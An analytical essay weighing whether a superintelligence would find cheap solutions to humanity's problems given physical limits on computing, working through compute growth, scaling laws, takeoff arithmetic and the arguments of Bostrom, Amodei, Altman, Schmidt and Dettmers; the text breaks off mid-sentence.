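# Would superintelligence find cheap solutions to humanity's problems, given the physical limits on computing?

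## The claim, the objection and the terms needed to judge them

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that was better at this work than any person could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Much of the writing since then is about the dangers. A separate dispute is about what such a machine could do for people, and in particular whether it would find cheap ways to deal with disease, climate change and poverty.

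People who think a superintelligence would find cheap solutions argue that humans have failed to solve these problems partly because they think slowly and can each hold only so much in mind. They expect a far better mind to see solutions that every human has missed, some of which would cost little to carry out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), listed disease, poverty and environmental destruction among the things that a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology" could eliminate. Nanotechnology here means machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, so Bostrom assumes extraordinary tools as well as ideas, and he does not estimate what eliminating these problems would cost.

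The objection from physics is that intelligence has to run on something. A computer needs energy, gives off heat and has to move data from place to place, and all of this bounds how much calculation it can do. As computers near those bounds, each further gain costs more than the one before. A superintelligence trying to improve itself would meet the same rising costs, so progress would come in increments, without a sudden break. Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, made this argument with an engineer's background, having worked for years on fitting AI models onto less hardware. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever people can.)

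Judging either side requires a picture of AI more recent than 2023. The systems of December 2026 work as agents that write and run code, use other software and carry out many-step tasks on their own, though none is a superintelligence. Dettmers, who does not believe in superintelligence, wrote in January 2026 that agents should now write more than 90% of code and text. AI systems have also proved long-open mathematical conjectures. According to *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the group's index of combined ability tests in mid-September, and newer models have since passed it.

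### Counting computation

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to be far ahead of people in nearly every field, from protein chemistry to diplomacy. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was ahead of people only in chess, and in Bostrom's view not vastly ahead even there. Bostrom also rules out companies and the scientific community. They do things no individual could, but they aren't unified enough to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a live conversation with "the scientific community".

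Compute is the amount of calculation available to build or run an AI system. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, so multiplying 2.5 by 1.2 takes one FLOP. Training an AI system means adjusting its internal numbers using huge quantities of data. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that a human brain's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which would make Grok 4's training run about 500 times larger.

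The FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed, and FLOP per joule, which measures energy efficiency. A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second while drawing 100 watts does 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is about the efficiency Davidson and colleagues consider possible today.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude make a million. Counting this way turns multiplication into addition, which helps when several things grow at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and about four orders, or a factor of 10,000, over the whole period.

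Raw compute leaves out improvements in software. A training method that reaches the same ability with half the calculation has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gain from better software. "Software" here includes better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for software gains, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Combined with the fivefold yearly growth in raw compute, the best guess means effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. The ends of the range give tenfold and 250-fold. An older study, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a software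 gain of only 2.8-fold a year, though the study looked only at the first stage of training.

The definition treats the software gain as a single multiplier, but the multiplier can depend on how much compute one has. Epoch AI's essay describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Someone with few chips therefore gets less out of the same invention, and a forecast in which software improves rapidly while hardware stays fixed may include gains that only appear with more compute.

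A scaling law is a measured formula that links a model's error to the compute, data and size that went into training it. A simple version has the form

error = a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is compute and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to experiments. Suppose b is 0.046 (an invented value, chosen for round results). Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by a tenth: from 100 to 90, then to 81, then to about 73 after a thousandfold increase. The same multiplication buys a smaller and smaller reduction. Dettmers accepts that scaling laws hold and builds on this feature of them, in the slogan that linear progress needs exponential resources.

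Whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years makes linear progress on that scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses chess to illustrate that measures of AI ability have no agreed scale, so the same history can look incremental on one chart and explosive on another. Error on a training task is also a poor guide here, since nobody wants lower error for its own sake and the claim depends on how many problems get solved.

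### Takeoff, explosion, singularity

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its length depends on how much has to change and how fast the change happens. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes a thousandfold rise in effective compute. If effective compute grew fiftyfold a year, takeoff would last about 21 months. If AI researchers working at machine speed pushed the rate to fiftyfold a week, it would last about 12 days. Bostrom thought takeoff could be "a matter of days rather than years".

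An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. The singularity hypothesis goes a step further. *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks it into a quantity, usually intelligence, the prediction that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the prediction that the acceleration will cause a break in human history. A toy model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985 shows where the mathematical name comes from. Suppose computers double in speed in two years, and that AI does all the work of designing the next generation. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up:

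2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

No real process will reach infinity by a fixed date, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces this to the time each round of improvement takes. The rounds would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If every round takes at least some minimum time, a singularity is impossible, however large the gain per round. Such a minimum looks very likely, since chips take time to make and models take time to train.

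If no doubling of speed can take less than a month, Solomonoff's first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or just under four years in all, and each later one takes a month. This removes the singularity, but speed still multiplies by about 4,000 every year until something else limits it.

An argument may refute the singularity without refuting the claim about cheap solutions. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejected the idea of a world transformed in seconds or days in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), because of "real physical and practical limits" to building hardware and running biological experiments. Yet the same essay predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which might be fast enough for people who have a disease.

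### Four links

The claim breaks into four links, and each needs the ones before it:

1. Effective compute keeps growing.
2. More effective compute yields more ability.
3. More ability finds solutions that people have missed.
4. Those solutions are cheap to carry out.

People tend to overestimate how likely a chain like this is to hold. Someone who gives link 1 an 80% chance, and each later link an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all four links together a 41% chance. A link can also be partly true. Effective compute might grow another hundredfold and then stop, and the solutions might be cheap for malaria but expensive for the climate.

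The objection from physics applies directly to only one half of the growth in effective compute. Energy and heat limit how many FLOP a machine can perform, but they don't directly limit how much a better program gets out of each one. (Dettmers argues separately that gains from better programs are also limited, because the transformer is already close to the best design that physical hardware allows.) The objection affects the other three links only indirectly. If compute stops growing early, AI gains less new ability and so finds fewer new solutions. But the physics of chips doesn't affect how many overlooked solutions AI could find with the ability it already has, or what it costs to vaccinate a village.

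Likewise, abundant compute would not be enough to establish the rest of the argument. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a doubt about link 2. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a mathematical result or code that must run. Where no such check exists, even unlimited compute might not help much.

Amodei uses an idea from economics to consider whether greater ability would find what people have missed. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once the planes run out, hiring more pilots achieves little. Amodei proposes similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. If answering a question requires following patients for ten years, the scarce input is time.

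A cheap solution is one that costs far less to carry out than today's best method, which is different from one that is cheap to find. Bostrom observes that, hardware aside, copying an artificial mind costs almost nothing, which affects the cost of finding a solution. If a treatment costs $1,000 a patient and an AI designs a replacement that costs $10, the replacement is a cheap solution. If the ingredients and a nurse's time cost $4 whatever the design, then $4 is the cost floor, which further thought cannot lower.

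Dettmers also disputes these later links, with arguments that depend little on the physics of computing. He argues that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, so each adds less, and that the spread of a technology depends on people putting it to use and hardly at all on how capable it is. Either argument could be right even if compute grew for another century.

### When a limit matters

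The speed of light is a limit on aircraft, but it has no practical effect on flight times. An airliner cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, and light travels more than a million times faster. The limit would matter to a traveller who wanted to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun within a year, because that star is over four light years away.

A limit is binding if it stops progress before a given outcome is reached, so the same limit can bind for one outcome and not for another. Nobody in this dispute denies that computing has a limit. The critic has to show that the limit is too low for AI to find the solutions.

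One such ceiling is the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. Davidson and colleagues estimate that today's chips could become about 6.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 3 million times) more efficient before they reached it. The limit is therefore unlikely to be what stops AI in the next few years.

Progress can stall well before it reaches a physical limit. Airliners have cruised at about the same speed since around 1960, far below the speed of light, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and fuel costs money. Davidson and colleagues say AI progress could also slow long before the physical limits, through diminishing returns or regulation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds other limits that are closer, including the best that silicon chips can do and the supply of training data.

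Dettmers's case also rests on nearby limits, not on the Landauer limit. Dettmers argues that moving data between memory and processor has become the resource-intensive part of computing, and that chip designers have used up their one-off improvements. In December 2025 Dettmers predicted that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" before it hit a binding limit.

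## The case that superintelligence would find solutions people have missed

Suppose compute keeps growing for decades. Anyone who expects cheap solutions still has to explain why more intelligence would turn them up. The explanation usually runs like this:

1. Human minds are not the best that physics allows.
2. People have searched only a small part of the space of possible medicines, materials, machines and policies.
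3. Once a machine intellect exists, copying it and speeding it up cost little.
4. So a superintelligence would find good solutions that people have overlooked.

The first premise is hard to deny. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and it evolved long before anyone needed to design a vaccine. Speed alone leaves a lot of room for improvement. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person, completing a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

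This is an estimate of what physics allows, and it doesn't cover how many chips such a mind would need. Amodei assumes millions of copies of a slower mind, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on the hardware used to train it. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years of thinking every year. But they might all have the same blind spots, in which case they would achieve less than ten million different people. Each copy also uses chips and electricity.

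The second premise is true by an enormous margin, but the size of that margin is a problem for the argument. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Nature and laboratories together have tried almost none of them. A machine that searches a million times faster than people will also try almost none of them, so it needs a way to narrow the search.

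Superintelligence might find solutions people have missed by learning patterns in nature. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that most things in nature, from a cell's behaviour to a planet's orbit, have a stable structure that has survived over time. That suggests a pattern a neural network could learn. The main example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape without trying every possible way the chain could fold. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, according to Fortune (2026). If most natural systems can be learned this way (Hassabis says "maybe"), a machine could discard nearly all bad designs before anyone builds them. The reasoning fits disease better than poverty, because cells have kept much the same machinery for billions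 of years, while an economy changes whenever people learn something new about it.

### What Bostrom, Amodei and Altman expect

Bostrom drew the boldest conclusion from these premises in 2003, writing that it is hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not solve "or at least help us solve". He expected a superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee, because it would be better at research than any human, and possibly better than all humans together. The most important was mature molecular manufacturing, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Bostrom's list of its applications includes very powerful computers, the end of ageing and disease, and the revival of people frozen after death.

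The argument depends mostly on nanotechnology, and forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory. Without one, the argument is mostly reduced to the claim that superintelligence would "at least help us solve" our problems. That claim is weak, because a machine that improved the delivery schedule for vaccines would be helping to solve disease.

In 2024, Amodei made a smaller prediction and gave more evidence for it: powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. "Powerful AI" means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR, a technique for editing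 genes. Amodei bases the prediction on the view that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei argues that intelligence is the scarce input. His evidence is that a tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many successful projects were also small and poorly funded, and some discoveries could have been made years earlier. Amodei's example is CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for gene editing.

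The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In 1987 biologists had noticed only some odd repeated stretches of DNA. Experiments showed in 2007 that these were part of an immune system, and the editing tool followed in 2012. So for most of those 25 years, people didn't know what the repeats were for. Someone much cleverer might have guessed sooner but would still have had to check. Amodei also mentions that promising work, including the work behind mRNA vaccines, often waited years for support from other scientists. A machine with good ideas could face the same delay.

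Still, I would not dismiss the general point on account of one example, 

since the repeated success of the same few researchers is harder to explain away.

Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and Amodei thinks cuts of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, the rate would fall by 64% in half a century and 87% in a century, so AI would have to improve on the old trend as well as speed it up. Amodei rejects faster timetables, such as a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. Amodei is less sure about poverty than about disease, since corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix with inventions, but expects AI research to make dealing with climate change far less costly.

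Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 blog post, that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" AI could work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on earth. He argued that a shortage of compute would force a choice between the two, so he proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

Ten gigawatts would provide 10²³ FLOP per second if all the power reached the chips and they ran at 10¹³ FLOP per joule, the efficiency that Davidson and colleagues consider possible today. That would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about 83 minutes. But Altman doesn't explain why this amount of computing should be enough to cure cancer, rather than a tenth or a hundred times as much.

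In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. By that rule, going from 1 gigawatt to 10 adds only as much intelligence as going from 0.1 to 1. But he also claimed that the value of each added unit of intelligence rises faster than exponentially, so the latest step could be worth more than all the earlier ones combined. His argument depends on this claim, which he asserts without support.

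Most predictions from 2026 are bolder or nearer in time. In February, Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, and Alexander Wissner-Gross published a plan to solve every problem that makes life "short, expensive, or unfair" within a decade. Its thesis, as summarised in The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*, is that experts' attention is the last bottleneck and that AI will supply a substitute at close to the cost of electricity. Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026) reported that the 92-page plan drew praise and derision. In Metatrends' *Solving Everything*, Diamandis had already answered Altman's choice between cancer and tutoring by predicting that more compute would soon let people solve "ALL of our hardest problems".

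Hassabis told Fortune that moving drug discovery from the laboratory bench to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". By October 2026, he expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier that year, and saw difficult but not insurmountable obstacles. The Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) adds that Isomorphic Labs, his drug company, was still preparing for its first human trial. The thousandfold forecast is for finding candidate drugs, and no one forecasts a gain close to that in curing patients.

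In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects many treatments that "work really well out of the blue", and warns that they could overwhelm an approval system that typically takes seven to eight years to approve a drug. Without faster approval, only drugs that entered the system in the first two or three years of a decade would reach patients by the end of it.

### Does the missing solution exist?

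All these forecasts depend on there being a solution to find. If nobody has found a cheap solution to a problem, people may have missed it, or there may be none. For example, nobody has designed a working perpetual motion machine because the laws of physics rule it out, and greater intelligence would not change that.

A solution can also exist without being cheap. Alchemists spent centuries looking for a way to turn lead into gold. Physicists eventually found one, but it takes a particle accelerator and costs vastly more than the gold is worth.

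How much a failed search should count against a solution depends on how thorough the search was. Say someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a cheap solution to some problem exists, and that people would by now have had an 80% chance of finding it if it did. They haven't found it. The chance that it exists then falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

If people had barely looked, and would have had only a 5% chance of finding it, the answer is 49%, so we learn almost nothing from their failure. This is why it matters so much that the second premise holds for the particular problem. The vast number of untested proteins is little evidence of how well economists have searched for ways to end poverty.

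Cheap solutions are in one respect less likely to have been missed, because a cheap solution to a costly problem is usually worth a fortune and many people will already have looked for it. Some still go unfound for a long time, especially when the finder can't profit from them. For example, a company has little reason to test a medicine that it cannot patent.

Oral rehydration is the best example I know of a cheap solution that people missed. Cholera kills by draining the body of water and salt, and for a long time the effective treatment was a drip, which poor countries could rarely provide. In the 1960s doctors showed that most patients could drink the fluid instead if it contained sugar as well as salt, because sugar helps the gut absorb the salt and water. People had kept these ingredients in their kitchens for centuries, but they had to understand the gut before they could turn them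 into a treatment that cost a few cents.

So people have overlooked cheap solutions before, and it is unlikely that they have now found them all. But we can't tell from history how many are left, or whether the problems people most want to solve have any. Books on the history of medicine cover discoveries that worked far more than searches that failed because there was nothing to find.

One complaint about the claim that superintelligence would find solutions people have missed is that nobody could ever prove it wrong. 21st Century Tech's *What Peter Diamandis Meant When He Said AI Will Solve Everything* reports Diamandis's view that AI will unlock discoveries people can't yet imagine. If those discoveries don't appear, a believer can always reply that the machine wasn't yet intelligent enough. Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, similarly objected that it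 is hard to attach a probability or a timeline to the promise of an AI-made utopia.

Defenders of this view can point to past discoveries that nobody foresaw. In 1980 no one could have described CRISPR gene editing, yet someone who predicted a far better way to edit genes would have been right. This is a good answer to critics who ask for a description of the solution in advance. But the prediction still can't be tested, because it is too vague for anyone to show that it is false.

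Forecasts are easier to check when they give a date. Diamandis and Wissner-Gross name 2035. Amodei's 2024 forecast was harder to check because its 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI arrives, and people can disagree about when that is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei dropped that condition and wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If most of them are still incurable in late 2036, the optimistic forecast will have failed, though "could" leaves some room for argument.

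### Schmidt's bet on the climate

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued at an AI summit in October 2024 for betting on AI to solve climate change, though he didn't claim that it certainly would. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* quotes him as saying that the world will miss its climate targets in any case because people are "not organized" to meet them, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* adds his prediction that AI's "enormous needs" for power would outweigh efforts to save energy.

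The bet can be written as a simple inequality. Let D be the climate damage still to come if governments constrain AI and no machine finds a solution. Let p be the amount by which leaving AI unconstrained raises the chance of a solution, f the share of D that the solution would still prevent, after subtracting what it costs to carry out, and E the extra damage from powering AI. The bet pays if

p × f × D > E

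Suppose, for illustration, that D is 100 and E is 2. If a solution would prevent half the damage, p has to be more than 4%, which sounds like a good bet. If the solution comes so late or costs so much that it prevents only a twentieth of the damage on balance, p has to be more than 40%.

Here, p is the amount by which constraints reduce the chance that AI solves the problem, not the chance itself. If unconstrained AI has a 30% chance of finding a solution and constrained AI has 28%, then p is 2% and the bet loses even in the favourable case. Constraints might also only delay the solution. Suppose AI has a 30% chance either way, and a two-year delay cuts the damage prevented from 50 to 47. Removing the constraints then gains 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 but loses 2.

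Schmidt's premise about the climate goals lends little support to the bet either. Even if the world misses its target, cutting emissions remains worthwhile, because 2 degrees of warming does less harm than 3. If the problem is that people are "not organized", a clever idea will help only if it needs less organisation than existing methods. A cheap enough solution might, because people would adopt it to save money, but an expensive one would face the same political obstacles.

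Marcus attacked the bet, arguing that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI and should not be deciding for everyone. He said that nobody had set out the odds or the costs, and that the benefits were only promised, while demand for power was already visibly growing. He also argued that generative AI, which uses most of the power, was the wrong kind, and that money would do more good if spent on more specialised systems, which might help with the climate.

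Parts of this argument are now out of date. Marcus wrote that generative AI couldn't reason reliably about river-crossing puzzles, but such systems have since proved long-open mathematical conjectures. That makes p larger than it seemed in 2024, though proving a conjecture is quite different from finding a cheaper way to make steel. The demand for odds and costs still stands. The point about specialised systems does too, because the bet has to beat the best alternative. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* describes Schmidt as offering two futures, one that misses the targets without AI and one that emits more but has AI's help, but a third option is to build AI and power it cleanly.

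Elsayed-Ali (2025) set Schmidt's optimism beside the growth in emissions at Google and Microsoft, which were up by 48% and about 29%. Those are steep rises, but each company was emitting less than a thousandth of the world's carbon dioxide. The larger danger is that governments take the bet as a reason to stop cutting emissions elsewhere, which would make E many times bigger. Someone can reasonably oppose limits on AI's energy use and still think it would be reckless to abandon climate policy because of a possible invention.

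Moving fast also has drawbacks other than extra emissions. Bostrom argued in 2003 for building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology. Amodei now wants companies to slow down, even though he expects AI to bring cures for most major diseases and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two to make it safe would greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. On that view, a delay may be justified even though some people would die whom faster progress would have cured.

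## The case that physical limits keep progress incremental

Dettmers expects AI progress to slow on its own, whereas Amodei's call for a slowdown assumes that AI would otherwise keep improving quickly. Dettmers thinks much of the talk about superintelligence comes from people who treat it as a philosophical thought experiment and forget that all computation is physical.

In his view, linear progress needs exponentially more resources, which better chips have so far supplied. Once chips stop improving, the resources needed for each step will multiply until nobody can supply them, not even a superintelligence trying to improve itself. Such a machine could fill gaps in what AI can do but would not extend the frontier.

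### Why moving data is expensive

A processor can work only on numbers that have reached its arithmetic circuits. To shorten the wait for numbers, chips have caches, small stores of memory close to those circuits. A typical desktop processor has three levels. L1, the nearest, holds tens of kilobytes and delivers a number in about 4 ticks of the chip's clock. L2 holds around a megabyte and takes about 15 ticks, and L3 holds tens of megabytes and takes about 50. Dettmers points out that all three use the same technology. The bigger ones are slower because they take up more space and signals have further to travel.

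Smaller transistors help arithmetic more than memory. Dettmers says memory now covers almost all of a chip's area. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip with the circuits for 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but it would be useless because its memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough.

Dettmers also writes that the penalty for moving data grows with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay along a plain wire. A wire twice as long has twice the resistance and needs twice as much charge to carry a signal, so the signal takes four times as long. But chip designers put amplifiers along the longer wires, which makes the delay grow roughly in proportion to length. Distance is therefore still a limit, but often a milder one than he suggests.

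The same reasoning leads Dettmers to think that AI software has little room left to improve. A language model has to process each piece of text by itself and also gather information from other pieces, which may be far away in memory. The transformer does both in about the simplest way possible, so he calls it "close to physically optimal". He gives no calculation to support this. The claim matters because a design that got the same results with a tenth of the arithmetic would be worth as much as ten times the chips.

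### Brains and calories

Dettmers compares computers with animals, arguing that human intelligence has reached its physical limit and that computers are close to theirs. An animal can support only as many neurons as its food will power, and he says a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99% accuracy. Cooking let humans get more energy from food and so support bigger brains. But a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and Dettmers thinks her gut could not supply enough energy if human brains were any larger.

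He may be right about primates, but a computer doesn't have to divide its energy between a brain and a gut. The 10 gigawatts that Altman hopes to use would power 500 million human brains.

In 2015 Dettmers estimated that running the brain's algorithms would take at least 10²¹ FLOP per second, and concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, objected to how Dettmers counted the calculations in each neuron. Dettmers had multiplied the number of synapses (connections from other neurons) by the number of branches they sit on, as if every synapse needed a separate calculation with every branch. Byrnes would add the two numbers instead, because most synapses aren't on any given branch. This and similar changes elsewhere made the total about 50,000 times lower. Byrnes offered this as a reason to distrust Dettmers's figure,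 not as a new estimate of how much computation the brain does.

Even the original figure of 10²¹ FLOP per second is less daunting than it was. At today's 10¹³ FLOP per joule, it would take 100 megawatts, and the largest AI data centres already use more than that. Dettmers could reply that so many chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. That is a serious engineering problem, but engineers have more ways to work around it than a primate has to overcome a shortage of food.

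### Linear progress at exponential cost

Dettmers gives two reasons why linear progress should need exponential resources. First, machines and materials take up space, so the more of them a project gathers in one place, the more they interfere with each other. Second, ideas overlap. Two unrelated ideas together can have ten times the effect of either alone, but a refinement of an old idea adds little. His example is particle physics, where experiments cost billions of dollars and have mostly ruled theories out.

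Suppose each step of improvement in AI takes ten times the compute of the one before, and a dollar buys ten times as much compute every few years. A company can then take a step every few years without spending more on each one. If chips stop improving, each step costs ten times as much as the last, so a $1 billion step is followed by steps costing $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Two steps after that, the cost reaches $100 trillion, which is roughly the world's annual economic output.

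Dettmers thinks chips have essentially stopped improving. He says that GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that the gains since then came from features that designers could add only once. Several of these features store numbers less precisely, using 16, 8 and then 4 bits for each number instead of 32. Each halving let a chip move twice as many numbers per second, but 4 bits can represent only 16 values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. The other features were Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers), high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and a unit that fetches data while the arithmetic continues.

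The 2018 date is approximate, since Nvidia was already selling chips with 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory in 2017. But the computer architect John Hennessy shares Dettmers's view that the easy improvements are over. He wrote in lecture slides from 2026 that the first decade of specialised chips was near its end, with "easy gains largely harvested". He noted that high-bandwidth memory delivers more data per second but does not shorten the wait for the first piece of data to arrive.

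Hennessy proposed new algorithms, models and chip designs, along with better manufacturing technology. Engineers could, for example, stack circuits in three dimensions to shorten the distances between them, if they can keep the stack cool. Davidson and colleagues also disagree that chips have reached their limit, and estimate that current chip technology could still improve about a hundredfold.

### The forecasts and their dates

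Dettmers has made several forecasts that people can check:

| Written | Forecast | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A singularity is unlikely | This century |
| About 2020 | Chips reach hard physical limits | "within a couple of years" |
| December 2025 | Further scaling becomes physically infeasible | After "maybe one, maybe two more years" |
| December 2025 | Improvements to racks of chips hit a physical wall | "2026 or 2027" |

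Dettmers expects the last large hardware gains to come from racks, which are cabinets of connected chips, because better connections can speed up AI even after the chips themselves stop improving.

The two forecasts from December 2025 run to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call them wrong. However, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in October 2026 that 60 gigawatts of data centres were under construction.

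Around 2020, Dettmers wrote that "our models will not improve much further". He thought two more orders of magnitude were realistic, plus one or two from networks that spread better across many chips. Training compute has since grown by about four orders of magnitude, by Epoch AI's estimate, and models can now do far more than they could in 2020. Much of the growth in compute came from buying more chips, so he may have been partly right about the chips themselves. But he was wrong about the more important question of what their limits would mean for AI, and his 2025 forecast rests on much the same reasoning.

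His claim that AGI will never happen also depends on a demanding definition. In 2020 he required AGI to avoid silly mistakes, and said he would largely agree with a more optimistic forecaster if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average. By 2025 he also required it to do physical work, and argued that robots would have limited impact because data from the physical world costs too much to collect. A machine that met neither requirement could still design a vaccine.

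### More researchers for the same doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with its results in various industries, products and firms, and found that progress takes more and more effort. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the workforce of the early 1970s would now need 36 years to achieve a doubling, instead of two. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up study found that ideas were getting harder to find outside the United States too.

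This is good evidence that progress takes more and more research effort. But the extra researchers achieved a great deal. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times in those four decades, which is a millionfold increase. Research effort grew by about 7% a year, while the number of transistors grew by about 41%.

As with chess ratings, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Transistor counts grew exponentially, but measured in doublings, that progress was linear and took exponentially growing effort, as Dettmers says. His slogan therefore fits one of the fastest sustained improvements in the history of technology, so it can't by itself show that progress in AI will be slow.

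Bloom and colleagues also found rising costs, not the wall that Dettmers predicts. For decades, companies kept paying more for each doubling because the chips were worth it. Dettmers has to show that the next steps in AI will cost more than they are worth, or more than anyone can pay. That may happen, since no company can keep multiplying its spending by ten. But AI could add researchers much faster than universities train them, and growth models give different answers about whether that would be enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research.

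### Allen's brake and Becker's exponentials

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves also raised the worry that ideas get harder to find. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by 2045. They argued that the deeper people go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them contrasting the identical transistors of a computer with the structures of the brain, each of which evolution has shaped for a particular job.

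According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought that human-level AI would need a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. He did not expect any of these by 2045. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can simulate a system they don't understand if they can scan it in enough detail.

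Nobody has done that with a human brain. AI developers made progress by training networks on huge amounts of text, which produced abilities they can't fully explain. The brain's complexity therefore held AI back much less than Allen expected. That complexity may be a bigger obstacle to curing brain diseases, where researchers have to deal with the brain itself. Even in biology, though, a machine can sometimes make progress despite this complexity. AlphaFold predicts protein structures even though nobody has a complete theory of how proteins fold.

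The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) set the brake against Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. One gets about that figure if the rate of progress doubles every ten years. The first decade then brings 20 years' worth, the second 40, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth:

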